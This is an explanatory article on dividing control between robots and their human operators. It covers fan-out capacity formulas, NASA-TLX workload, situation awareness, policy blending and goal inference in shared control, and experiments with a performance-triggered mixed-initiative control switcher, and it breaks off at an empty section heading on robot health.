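# Adaptive shared control and playbook automation for robot operators

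## Why shift control between people and robots?

Adaptive shared control and playbook automation are ways to change, during a task, how work is divided between one or more robots and their operator, the person who controls or supervises them. Engineers have developed them largely for uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. At one extreme, called teleoperation, the operator steers a single robot by hand over a video link. At the other, the robots carry out the whole mission and the operator only watches. Supervisory control is in between, with the operator setting goals for the automation, watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, divides this job into planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result.

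A fixed division of control between operator and robot suits some moments badly. Someone supervising four survey drones may have nothing to do for ten minutes, and then two drones run into bad weather while a third finds something that needs a decision. The same amount of automation is too much during the quiet period, when the operator's attention drifts, and too little during the busy one. The limits of one person's attention motivate several designs. Some blend the operator's commands with the machine's, others switch control when the robot performs badly or the operator has too much to do, and playbooks let the operator start a prepared routine with a single command.

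### How many robots can one person run?

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses two durations to describe how much attention a robot needs. Neglect time is how long, on average, an operator can ignore the robot before its performance drops below an acceptable threshold. Interaction time is how long the operator must then spend to bring it back to peak performance. Together, these values make up the robot's neglect tolerance. A teleoperated robot has almost no neglect time because it fails soon after the operator looks away. Greater autonomy lengthens neglect time, while a cluttered environment or a stricter threshold shortens it.

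From these two values follows the fan-out, the largest number of identical robots that one person can manage:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If a robot needs 20 seconds of attention and can then be left alone for 60 seconds, the operator can attend to three others like it in that time. The fan-out is therefore 60 ÷ 20 + 1 = 4 robots. With a fifth robot, attending to the other four would take 80 seconds, so each robot would perform below standard for 20 seconds of every cycle.

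In this example, four robots fill all 80 seconds of the operator's cycle. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. A 70 percent limit would allow 56 seconds of work per cycle, enough for two robots but not quite three.

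Their main criticism of the formula is that it has no term for waiting. People solve complex problems one at a time, so a robot in trouble may have to queue while the operator finishes with another. It may also wait because the operator has not noticed the trouble. Cummings and Mitchell add both delays to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In the example, ten seconds of waiting cuts the number of robots one operator can handle from four to three, and forty seconds cuts it to two. In the researchers' own simulation, one operator supervised four drones on a mission against air defences. Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67 percent, and most of the delay came from problems the operator had not noticed. Queues should shrink under management by exception, a more automated approach in which the machine acts by itself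 unless the operator overrules it, but unnoticed problems still lowered the prediction by 36 percent. Even the revised formula gives only an upper limit on capacity.

Switching between robots also takes time. An operator who returns to a robot must first work out what it has been doing, and Crandall and colleagues point out that the robot's performance can keep falling in the meantime. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues review, switching tasks slowed responses by several seconds. The formula also assumes that no robot's progress depends on another's.

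Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, compared such predictions with what people did. Twelve participants ran teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots, which fetched objects from a maze. After eight minutes the maze "blew up", destroying any robot still inside. The number of objects collected levelled off at six robots, while losses rose between four and six, so the best team size was somewhere in that range. None of the four published methods they tried predicted it consistently. The version with waiting times gave steady answers that were too low. The basic formula gave larger answers when the researchers used times measured on larger teams, because neglect time changed with team size. Operators with two robots had time to spare and used it to micromanage, changing routes whenever a robot seemed to behave oddly.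 Operators with eight let the robots run to their goals, which also lay deeper in the maze, and were worse at choosing which robot to help next.

Fan-out is therefore a rough guide to capacity, and it depends on the operator's habits as well as on the robot. It also relies on averages over the whole mission, which don't show how demand for the operator's attention varies. For example, two robots may need help within the same ten seconds and then neither may need it for several minutes.

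### Workload, awareness and the loop

Workload is how much of an operator's mental capacity the task takes up at a given time. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, puts it more broadly, as what it costs a person to accomplish the mission. The questionnaire in her title is the standard measure. After a task, or during it, operators rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the full procedure they also go through all 15 possible pairs of these scales and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they pick a scale, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight:

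overall score = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

Many researchers skip the paired comparisons and average the six ratings without weights, which can change the result. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025) reports a very small online survey in which the same seven people averaged about 52 without weights and 65 with them. Scores from studies that used different versions are therefore hard to compare. Hart also sees no prospect yet of a "redline", a score above which workload is too high whatever the task. A design that lowers the average by ten points may make the work easier without preventing any overload.

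Experimenters can track an operator's workload during the main task by adding a small secondary one, such as answering text messages. Slow or missing answers suggest that the main task leaves little spare capacity. However, the secondary task can disturb what the experimenter wants to observe. In a missile-control simulation that Chen and colleagues describe, instant messages drew participants away from the main task and left them less aware of it when they returned.

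Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. This definition, from the engineer Mica Endsley, dominates the field. A drone operator might see that the fuel reading has dropped, understand that a headwind is the cause, and foresee that the drone will not get home. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, surveyed 14 systematic reviews and found that researchers still dispute whether the term names one thing or several mental processes. Of the 38 measuring tools in those reviews, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique had the most evidence of validity. In this technique, the experimenter stops a simulation, hides the displays, asks the operator where each vehicle is or what it will do next, and checks the answers against the simulator's record. Asking operators to rate their own awareness is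 easier, but they cannot report what they failed to notice.

Nobody can freeze a real mission to measure an operator's awareness. Festa, Kim and colleagues, including Endsley, give this limitation as a reason to look for signals in the brain instead in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (2025). A good awareness score also doesn't guarantee good work. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance.

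An operator is out of the loop when they have not followed the automation closely enough to take over well. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) define the term for cars in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, and their definition also applies readily to robots. A driver who physically controls the vehicle and monitors the situation is in the loop. A driver who monitors while the automation steers is on the loop, and one who has stopped monitoring is out of it, even with both hands on the wheel. Merat and colleagues treat these states as a continuum because attention fades gradually. To assess whether someone was out of the loop, researchers usually measure takeover performance. They return control to the person and record how soon that person acts, how well they steer and whether they avoid a collision, then compare the results with those of people who drove manually throughout.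 Eye tracking shows where the person was looking beforehand, which helps distinguish drivers who were on the loop from those who were out of it.

### What relief costs

Automation often works as intended in routine operation. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which Manzey and colleagues gave participants an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated system but was occasionally wrong. With the aid, participants did better at diagnosing faults and at a second task. But about half of them followed a wrong diagnosis when the aid produced one, and those who had worked with the most automation did worse when they returned to manual control.

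What operators do with the attention that automation frees seems to matter. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews a flight-simulation experiment in which people who monitored the engines manually caught more than 70 percent of the faults. When automation monitored the engines while participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand, they caught far fewer of the faults that the automation missed. The drop disappeared when supervising the automation was their only job. This suggests that the other tasks competed for their attention, more than that people are generally unable to supervise a machine. Having nothing else to do doesn't solve the problem either. In another simulator study, pilots who flew with high automation and didn't need to interact with it tended to think about unrelated matters instead of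 planning ahead.

Reliability makes the problem worse. Chen and colleagues report that operators rely most on the most accurate aids and are then more likely to follow them when they are wrong. Automation may not reduce workload even when it works properly. Hart notes that watching for rare events can produce very high workload ratings because it is boring. In drone experiments summarised by Chen and colleagues, Ruff and colleagues found in one study that management by exception lowered workload, and in a later one that workload under it rose with time pressure.

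Automation can lower workload while it works but leave the operator unprepared when it fails. A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues examined this trade-off across many experiments. But removing the automation would again limit how many robots one person can run.

### Levels of autonomy, and changing them

A machine's level of autonomy, or level of automation, is how much of a task it decides and does itself. A widely used scale, which Chen and colleagues reproduce from Parasuraman and others, has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, and at level 5, called management by consent, it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6, called management by exception, it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the operator.

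An obvious compromise is an intermediate level of automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload in a dynamic control task* (1999) explored intermediate levels as a way to keep the operator involved. The first of the drone experiments by Ruff and colleagues provides some support for this idea. Awareness was highest under management by consent, higher even than under manual control, and lowest under management by exception.

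But consent takes time, and busy operators have little of it. In a simulator, pilots under time pressure often approved the automation's actions without noticing conflicts. In another simulation, with four drones, operators whose missions needed frequent replanning did worst at a level of automation close to management by consent. Olson and Sarter surveyed airline pilots, who preferred to give consent in normal conditions and to manage by exception when workload was high or time was short. If the best level of automation varies with conditions, a fixed level will not always be suitable.

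William Rouse, an American systems engineer, had already worked on this idea in the 1970s and 1980s under the name adaptive aiding. The computer should help when the operator needs it and withdraw when the need passes, so that the person does enough of the work to stay competent at it. Much of the later research concerns how a system could recognise that need, and whether the system itself should act on it.

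### Who has control, and who moves it

In shared control, a person and a machine act on the same task at the same time, and the system combines their commands. Crandall and colleagues mention a mild form, safeguarding, in which the operator keeps most of the authority. For example, a robot might follow the joystick until it is about to hit a wall. In a stronger form, the robot merges the operator's instruction with its own reading of the surroundings. In traded control, the person and the machine take turns. For example, an operator might give a robot a destination, let it drive there and then take over the camera.

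A separate matter is who decides when the division of work changes. In adaptive automation the system decides, using a trigger: an event or measurement, such as a drop in the robot's performance or a sign that the operator is overloaded. In adaptable automation the operator decides. Any combination is possible:

| | Adaptive: the system decides when | Adaptable: the operator decides when |
|---|---|---|
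| **Shared control** | The machine's share of the steering grows as an obstacle gets closer | The operator turns a dial to set the machine's share |
| **Traded control** | The robot takes over driving when the operator's workload passes a limit | The operator hands a patrol to the robot and later takes it back |

Many systems mix the two columns. Where operator and system may each change who is in control, researchers speak of mixed-initiative control.

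A play is a prepared routine for one or more robots, such as searching an area or escorting a convoy. A playbook is the set of available plays together with the interface and planner that carry them out. The name comes from team sports, where one call starts a pattern that several players have practised. Playbooks were originally adaptable, meaning that the operator makes the call, and this is central to Miller and Parasuraman's case for treating automation as something a person delegates to. A system that starts a play by itself when the operator's workload rises adds an adaptive trigger to this design. Operators who call a play themselves know that it is running and why, but when the system calls it, they must first notice the change. Unnoticed events were the largest source of delay in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation.

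## How can a person and a robot steer together?

Of the designs that divide work between an operator and a robot, shared control is the closest to steering by hand. The operator keeps moving a joystick or steering wheel, and software changes the command on its way to the motors. In a typical system the software repeats four steps many times a second:

1. It reads the operator's input, such as the direction in which they are pushing the joystick.
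2. It infers the goal, for example which object on a table the operator wants the robot arm to pick up.
3. It computes the command that would take the robot to this goal without any help.
4. It combines this command with the operator's and sends the result to the motors.

Some systems skip the second step because there is only one goal, as when a car has to stay in its lane.

### Averaging two commands

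The simplest way to combine the commands is a weighted average, or linear blend:

u = (1 − a) · u_operator + a · u_robot

Here u is the command that the motors receive, and a is the arbitration weight, a number from 0 to 1 that sets the machine's share. At 0 the operator has full control, and at 1 the robot does. Suppose each command is a pair of speeds in metres per second, to the right and forward. The operator pushes straight ahead, (0, 1), while the robot's own command, (0.6, 0.8), veers right towards an object. With a = 0.6 the blend is

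0.4 · (0, 1) + 0.6 · (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.88)

The robot heads about 22 degrees to the right. Its own command would have taken it 37 degrees to the right.

*Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) calls this scheme policy blending and shows that many earlier methods are versions of it. For instance, a system that pushes the robot away from obstacles blends with a constant weight. A system that takes over to complete a grasp once the hand is close enough switches the weight from 0 to 1.

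The average of two good commands can be a bad one. Suppose a wall 4 metres wide is centred 4 metres ahead of the robot. The operator steers left of it with (−0.6, 0.8), and the robot's command steers right of it with (0.6, 0.8). Either command alone would clear the wall by a metre. With equal weights, the sideways speeds cancel and the robot drives straight into the middle. If neither command changes, the robot hits the wall whenever the operator's weight is between about 0.17 and 0.83.

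Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, attributes this failure to the linear blend using only the robot's single best plan, which ignores the other good routes it could have taken. Trautman instead assigns a probability to every combination of paths that the operator, the robot and any people nearby might take, and the robot follows its part of the most probable combination. A combination is more probable if nobody collides and the robot stays close to the operator's intended path. In the example, the robot's good paths form two clusters, one on each side of the wall, and an operator who steers left makes the left cluster more probable.

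The linear blend turns out to be a special case of this method, in which the robot's good paths form a single bell-shaped cluster. The weight is then

a = γ ÷ (γ + σ)

where σ is the variance of the robot's plan and γ sets how far the robot may depart from the operator's input. With σ = 1 and γ = 1.5 the weight is 0.6, as in the first example. A more certain plan has a smaller σ and earns the robot a larger share. So averaging is reasonable on open ground, where there is one sensible way to go, and unsafe where there are two. Trautman's argument is mathematical, and the alternative is only as good as its model of what people are likely to do.

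Opposing commands can also cancel out and leave the robot still. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that the operator can always get it moving again with a different input, except in contrived cases, such as a robot that opposes every input with exactly the weight needed to cancel it.

### Inferring the goal

A crude way to infer the goal is to pick the object nearest to the robot's hand. This ignores where the hand came from, which often says more about where it is going. Dragan and Srinivasa compare the path so far with the most efficient path to each object. If the hand would have made a long detour on its way to the cup, the operator probably doesn't want the cup. For a start S, a current position U and a possible goal G,

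score(G) = P(G) · exp[cost(S→G) − cost(S→U) − cost(U→G)]

P(G) is the probability of the goal before any movement. The cost from S to U is for the path the operator took, and the other two costs are for the best available paths. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores turns the scores into probabilities.

For example, suppose the cost is distance in units of 10 centimetres, and the hand has moved 3 units in a straight line. The cup was 4 units from the hand's starting point and is now 2 units away. The bottle was 7 units from the starting point and is now 4 units away. Reaching the cup by this route means a detour of 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 unit, while reaching the bottle means no detour. If both objects were equally likely at first, the cup's score is 0.37 times the bottle's, so the bottle has a probability of 73 percent, although the cup is closer.

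The software must infer which object the operator wants from the operator's input alone. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) warns that also using the robot's movement can create a feedback loop. The assistance moves the robot's hand towards the likeliest object, the software counts that movement as evidence for the object, and the assistance grows stronger.

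The operator may also want something that is not on the robot's list of goals. The method then still ranks the listed goals and may help towards a wrong one. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that checks whether any known goal explains the operator's input. If none does, the robot returns control to the operator, records how they do the task and adds the new goal to its list. In a user study, this outperformed earlier methods when the goal was new and still worked well when it was familiar.

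### Setting the robot's share

Dragan and Srinivasa propose that the arbitration weight should depend on confidence in the inferred goal. One simple measure rises as the hand gets closer:

confidence = max(0, 1 − d ÷ D)

where d is the distance to the inferred goal and D is a distance beyond which confidence is zero. If D is 50 centimetres, a hand 20 centimetres from the bottle gives a confidence of 0.6. The designer must then choose how to turn confidence into a weight. Timid assistance keeps the weight low even at high confidence, while aggressive assistance raises it even when the goal is in doubt.

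To compare the two, the researchers had eight people guide a robot arm with their own body movements and grasp the farther of two objects. They varied how aggressive the assistance was, how hard the task was and whether the robot had the right object. Aggressive assistance was preferable on hard tasks, while the participants were split on easy ones. This helps explain two earlier experiments that seemed to disagree. In one, by You and Hauser, users facing a complex motion problem preferred to click on a goal and let the robot do the rest. In the other, by Kim and colleagues, users preferred manual control for grasping objects, where automation saved little time. A later article, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), concludes that the weight should also reflect the robot's confidence in the user, and even the particular person.

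A weight that depends on confidence has a drawback: the operator gets little help until the goal is clear, which may be most of the way through the movement. Javdani and colleagues avoid choosing a goal at all. For each possible action, their software estimates how costly it would be to reach every goal afterwards, and it averages these costs according to how likely each goal is:

expected cost of an action = sum over goals of (probability of the goal × cost of reaching it after the action)

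Suppose two equally likely objects lie ahead, one to the left and one to the right. Moving 10 centimetres to the left might bring the hand 6 centimetres closer to one and 6 centimetres farther from the other, for no expected gain. Moving 10 centimetres forward might bring it 8 centimetres closer to both. The robot can therefore help from the start, even when it can't tell which object the operator wants. A penalty for departing from the operator's command keeps the robot from ignoring that command. This advantage disappears when there is only one possible goal, and *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) notes that the method is then identical to aggressive blending.

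Ten people with experience in robotics tried both methods, using joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup with a robot arm. They were significantly faster with the new method than with confidence-based blending, and they moved the joysticks less. Some of them began to let the arm do most of the movement, only nudging it towards the right object. Nobody did the task without assistance, so the experiment did not measure how much either method improves on manual control.

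### Predictive control and learned policies

More recent work replaces the average with an optimisation. In model predictive control, a computer simulates the robot's next few steps, finds the motion with the lowest total cost, carries out the beginning of it and then plans again. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, give the computer two things to minimise: the robot's distance from where the operator is steering it, and its distance from the likely goals. The balance between them depends on H, a measure of uncertainty about the goal that runs from 0 to 1:

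cost = H · (distance from the operator's command)² + (1 − H) · (average squared distance from the goals, weighted by probability)

H is the entropy of the goal probabilities, divided by its largest possible value. With six equally likely objects, H is 1 and the operator steers alone. If one object has a probability of 90 percent and the other five have 2 percent each, H is about 0.27, so the robot's share is 0.73. The software infers the goal from the joystick and from where the operator is looking. The planner must also keep the robot a minimum distance from obstacles, which prevents it from driving into the wall in the earlier example.

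Twenty people used this controller and two other predictive controllers to pick items from a crowded bin with an Xbox joystick. They took 4.4 seconds per item on average with the new controller, 11.2 seconds with one that left the operator in manual control until the hand was near a goal chosen in advance, and 24.7 seconds with one that pulled the hand towards objects according to their distance. The new controller also needed at least 60 percent less joystick movement than either of the others. However, it did not differ significantly on any NASA-TLX scale from the controller that averaged 11.2 seconds. Using gaze is a drawback for an operator who runs several robots, because the system loses one of its two sources of information when they look away.

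Other researchers apply the blending formula to learned policies, which are neural networks trained to choose a robot's actions. In HG-DAgger, an established training method, a person watches the robot and takes over completely whenever it goes wrong. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), the robot instead carries out a blend of the person's correction and the network's own action, and the network learns from that blend. This needs no list of goals, but it still averages actions, so in principle it can also fail at the wall. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) trains goal inference and the arbitration weight together. Most systems build the two separately, so goal inference never improves based on how useful the resulting assistance is.

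### Assistance felt through the wheel

In haptic shared control, a motor on the steering wheel or joystick adds the machine's force to the operator's. The motor pushes towards the path the software has planned, and the operator feels this and can go along with it or resist. If the motor pushes a steering wheel right with 3 newton-metres of torque and the driver pushes left with 5, the wheel turns left as if under 2 newton-metres.

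There is usually no explicit arbitration weight. The strength of the motor's push plays the same role, and limiting it guarantees that the operator can overpower the motor. The driving simulator in *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020) limited the push to 5 newton-metres, low enough for the driver to overcome at any time. *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021) sets the push from moment to moment by comparing the car's actual path with a target path, using two points on the road ahead.

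This arrangement makes disagreement more obvious than blending in software does. A driver feels the wheel pull before the car changes course, whereas an operator whose joystick command is blended in software learns of the robot's share only from how the robot moves. But a driver who disagrees with the motor has to push against it, which takes effort, and this is one reason to vary how strongly the motor pushes.

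### Assistance that adapts to the operator

So far the robot's share of control has depended on the goal or on the designer's choice. It can also depend on the operator's condition, if that condition can be measured while the operator works.

Grip is one such measurement. *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020) used forearm sensors to record muscle activity as drivers made a double lane change in a simulator. They drove manually, with haptic guidance from a steering motor at two fixed strengths, and with guidance that either strengthened or weakened as their grip tightened. Guidance that weakened with a tighter grip reduced both workload and the risk of leaving the lane, compared with manual driving and with fixed guidance. One plausible reason is that drivers grip harder when they are about to act, and the motor then resists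 them less.

Other designs respond to the operator's workload. In *Design and Evaluation of a Workload Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Framework*, Weng, Luo and colleagues had eight people steer a simulated remote vehicle along a path, and made the task harder by lowering the screen's refresh rate. Drivers put less effort into steering when the assistance adapted to their workload, and they followed the path just as well.

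*A Workload Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Scheme for Semi-Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports a larger experiment, with 24 participants. They shared the steering of a simulated military vehicle with navigation software, at a fixed speed, while also watching for targets. The experiment compared fixed haptic assistance with assistance that adapted to the driver's workload, whether their eyes were on the road and how hard they were turning the wheel. With adaptive assistance, participants reported lower workload and more trust in the automation, drove better and put less effort into steering. The experiment didn't compare either kind of assistance with manual driving, so it doesn't show that either reduces workload compared with steering alone.

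*Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared manual control with two kinds of assistance, using three groups of ten people. Participants used two handles to control two robot arms. They had to put blocks in a cup, insert test tubes in a rack, and hold a tube with one arm while putting a block in it with the other. The first group worked manually, and the second got help based on the geometry of the task. For the third, software estimated the operator's emotional state from video of the face, heart signals and arm movements. When it detected signs of frustration, stress, fatigue or sadness for a full second, the robot took over one arm and moved it towards an object, while the operator kept control of the other. Each arm was either manual or automatic at any moment, so this is traded control within a shared task.

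Participants later reviewed recordings of themselves and labelled how they had felt. The ratings below average the three tasks for the labels, and use scales from 0 to 10 for workload and control:

| | Manual | Help based on geometry | Help based on emotional state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of "focused" or "happy" | 56.7% | 71.4% | 79.2% |
| Labels of negative states | 13.4% | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Mental workload, blocks in cup | 4.3 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
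| Mental workload, tubes in rack | 7.4 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Feeling of overall control | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.4 |

The assistance made people more engaged but raised their mental workload on the first two tasks. Liang and colleagues attribute the added workload to the effort of learning how the robot would intervene. Most of the gain in engagement also appeared in the group whose assistance did not depend on emotion. On the test-tube task, participants in the emotion-based group completed less of the work on average than those in either other group. The software identified the operator's exact state only 26 percent of the time, so this was a weak test of whether assistance should depend on emotion. Each group had ten people and these ratings were not tested for significance, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

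A system can also adapt to how the operator reasons about the robot. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) assumes that people think only a few steps ahead about what a partner will do. In the simplest model, a person acts as if the robot contributed nothing. The software computes the robot's best response to that person, then a person's best response to that robot, and so on until it has five models of the operator. During the task, it checks many times a second which models best predict how the system moved, and chooses the robot's action by weighting all five according to their probabilities.

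The study had no human participants. In its first simulation, where the task was to steady an unstable system, the method lowered the total cost by 40 percent compared with responding only to the most probable model, and by 27.5 percent compared with averaging the robot's stored responses. However, the robot did far less, and the simulated person put in 4 to 8 percent more effort than under the alternatives. In a second simulation, with a two-jointed arm, the alternatives caused larger swings and made the simulated person work harder. The simulated people behaved according to mixtures of the same five models that the software was choosing among, so a real operator, who might fit none of them, would be a harder test.

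### Do operators still feel in control?

A common objection to blending is that operators lose their sense of control when a machine keeps altering their commands. An experiment by Javdani and colleagues with ten users gives this some support. The users knew they were faster with the method that helped towards all goals at once, but felt more in control with the simpler blend. Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (the blend) to 7 (the faster method), although this was not statistically significant. One user disliked the feeling that the robot had "a mind of its own".

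Newer results suggest the opposite. Liang and colleagues found that both assisted groups rated their control higher than the manual group did. Genua and colleagues found almost equal ratings for their own controller (5.65 out of 7) and for one that stayed manual until the hand was near the goal (5.80), even though the robot's average share was 0.68 under the first and only 0.23 under the second. The controller that sometimes pulled towards the wrong item scored 3.10.

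The robot's share of control therefore seems to matter less than whether the robot does what the operator is trying to do. This would also explain the earlier result, because the users who preferred simple blending were often pushing against the other method's movements. If so, inferring the operator's goal more accurately should improve the operator's sense of control more than lowering the robot's arbitration weight would.

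Even so, people can feel in control without keeping track of what the robot is doing. Participants in the experiment with two robot arms focused so hard on the camera view that they missed on-screen messages announcing the assistance, and some then briefly struggled against an arm that had started to move by itself.

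## Can the robot's performance decide who drives?

In traded control, a robot's poor progress can trigger a handover from operator to machine or from machine to operator. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, built and tested such a system, the Expert-guided Mixed-Initiative Control Switcher, with disaster response in mind. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, plant workers in protective suits steered robots by hand for hours because the industry did not trust the robots' autonomous functions.

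### How the control switcher works

The robot has two levels of autonomy. In teleoperation, the operator drives with a joypad. In autonomy, the operator clicks on a map and the robot drives there by itself. Both the operator and the switcher can change the level at any time, and each can override the other. When the switcher makes a change, an alarm sounds, a synthetic voice names the new level, and a message appears on the screen.

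To measure performance, the switcher compares the robot with an "expert". This is a route planner that has the destination and a map of the building, but no information about sensor noise or obstacles missing from the map. It continually calculates how fast the robot should be moving along the best route. The error at time t is

e_t = s_E − s_R

where s_E is the planner's speed and s_R is the robot's actual speed towards the goal. Brief dips in speed are normal, so the switcher smooths the error:

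E_t = α · e_t + (1 − α) · E_(t−1)

With α = 0.06, each new reading counts for 6 percent of the smoothed error and the previous value for 94 percent.

A first version switched whenever the smoothed error passed 0.07 metres per second. To choose this threshold and α, the researchers replayed runs in which operators had done all the switching and kept the values that best reproduced the operators' timing. This version switched far too often in a small pilot, so the researchers replaced the threshold with fuzzy logic, in which an error can be partly "medium" and partly "large" and the better-fitting label decides. An error starts to count as large at 0.065 and is fully large at 0.085. The switcher now acts only if the error is large and the robot is not reversing, since a reversing robot is probably backing out of a tight spot.

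Suppose an operator lets go of the joypad to answer a question. The robot stands still while the planner calls for 0.1 metres per second, the most the robot's speed can change in one step, so the raw error is 0.1. The smoothed error starts at zero and reaches 0.046 after ten readings, 0.071 after twenty and 0.074 at the 22nd, when "large" first fits it better than "medium". Because the error is now large and the robot is not reversing, the switcher changes to autonomy and the robot drives on to its destination. The switcher then restarts its average and cannot act again for a couple of seconds. If noise in the laser scanner later stalls the robot, the error builds up in the same way and control returns to the operator.

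This works only if the other party can do better and the operator accepts the change.

### The simulated robot

Sixteen people drove a simulated robot through an 11 by 13.5 metre arena and back. In one part of the arena, noise in the laser scanner hampered autonomous driving. In another, the operator had to look at ten cards, each with two three-dimensional shapes, and say whether the shapes were the same object rotated. Participants did one run in which only the system could switch who was driving and one in which either party could. Seven months earlier, the same people had done an identical run in which only the operator could switch.

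| Average per run | Only the operator switches | Only the system switches | Either may switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation time | 418.5 s | 392.3 s | 374.2 s |
| Collisions | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Time to finish the cards | 40.0 s | 33.2 s | 34.5 s |
| Wrong answers on the cards | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| NASA-TLX score | 43.6 | 28.9 | 33.2 |
| Switches | 10.4 | 3.1 | 13.6 |

Mixed-initiative control significantly reduced navigation time, time to finish the cards and workload compared with operator-only switching. Collisions and wrong answers did not differ significantly. People who did the cards without driving took 34 seconds, so driving no longer slowed operators down on the cards when the system could step in.

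Practice may explain part of this result, because everyone did the operator-only run first. When either the operator or the system could switch, the system made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches on average, and for four of the 16 participants it made none. Knowing that the system would step in may have helped more than the switches themselves. Most participants said they trusted the system to keep the robot moving if they neglected it. Workload was lowest when participants could not switch, which suggests that deciding when to switch adds to it.

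### The real robot

For the second experiment, Chiou and colleagues put the same software on a real robot in a university building. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first experiment, searched three areas for victims and hazard signs. A toy meerkat stood for a living victim and a teddy bear for a dead one. After each area, the operator had to sketch the locations of the victim and the sign and the robot's route on a floor plan. A box that was not on the map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces confused the laser scanner, and one office had weak Wi-Fi. Each participant worked under all three conditions, and the order varied between participants.

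| Average per run | Teleoperation only | Only the operator switches | Either may switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation time | 366.3 s | 327.9 s | 349.5 s |
| Collisions | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Time to finish the sketches | 60.3 s | 54.0 s | 54.8 s |
| Errors in the sketches | 1.42 | 0.83 | 1.50 |
| NASA-TLX score | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Switches | none | 9.1 | 15.1 |

The advantage of mixed-initiative control disappeared. Operators were significantly faster and reported less workload when they did all the switching themselves than when they used teleoperation. Navigation time under mixed-initiative control did not differ significantly from either alternative, although its workload advantage over teleoperation was borderline. The sketches showed no significant differences. With only twelve participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two switching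 arrangements, but it provides no evidence that the system's help was worth having.

### Conflict for control

In the mixed-initiative runs, the system made 3.4 of the 15.1 switches and operators made the other 11.7, which is 2.6 more than they made when only they could switch. The increase is consistent with operators undoing many of the system's switches, which may be what went wrong.

The switcher's planner assumed the robot should go straight to the centre of each room. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, and others struggled to get past the box. In both cases the robot fell behind the planner's ideal speed, so the switcher changed to autonomy and the operator, who had not finished, switched back. Chiou and colleagues call this a conflict for control. The switcher paused for a couple of seconds after each switch, but the conflicts lasted longer than the pause. Participants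 said they generally trusted the system but found it intrusive at times. Some thought it redundant because it was easy enough to switch themselves.

Runs in which the system switched more often also took longer (a correlation of 0.68). Conflicts may have slowed the runs, or the system may have stepped in more often for people who were already struggling.

The error shows that the robot has departed from the plan, but not why. It is the same whether the operator has neglected the robot or stopped to inspect a sign. The exception for reversing covers one kind of deliberate departure, and a designer could add others, but operators will always have reasons that nobody listed. Blended control has a similar problem when the software infers the wrong goal, but the operator usually keeps some influence over the robot's movement. A wrong switch removes all of that influence until the operator presses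 the button.

One remedy is to give the switcher more context. Chiou and colleagues suggest predicting the operator's destination, so that the switcher treats a detour towards a sign as a new goal instead of poor driving. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) adds information about the operator, including head pose. Another remedy, used in a later version of the switcher, is to have the operator and the system negotiate each transfer of control, so neither simply overrides the other. Compared with the original, this version avoided conflicts and led to fewer collisions, and operators found it less intrusive.

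### Robot vitals and robot health

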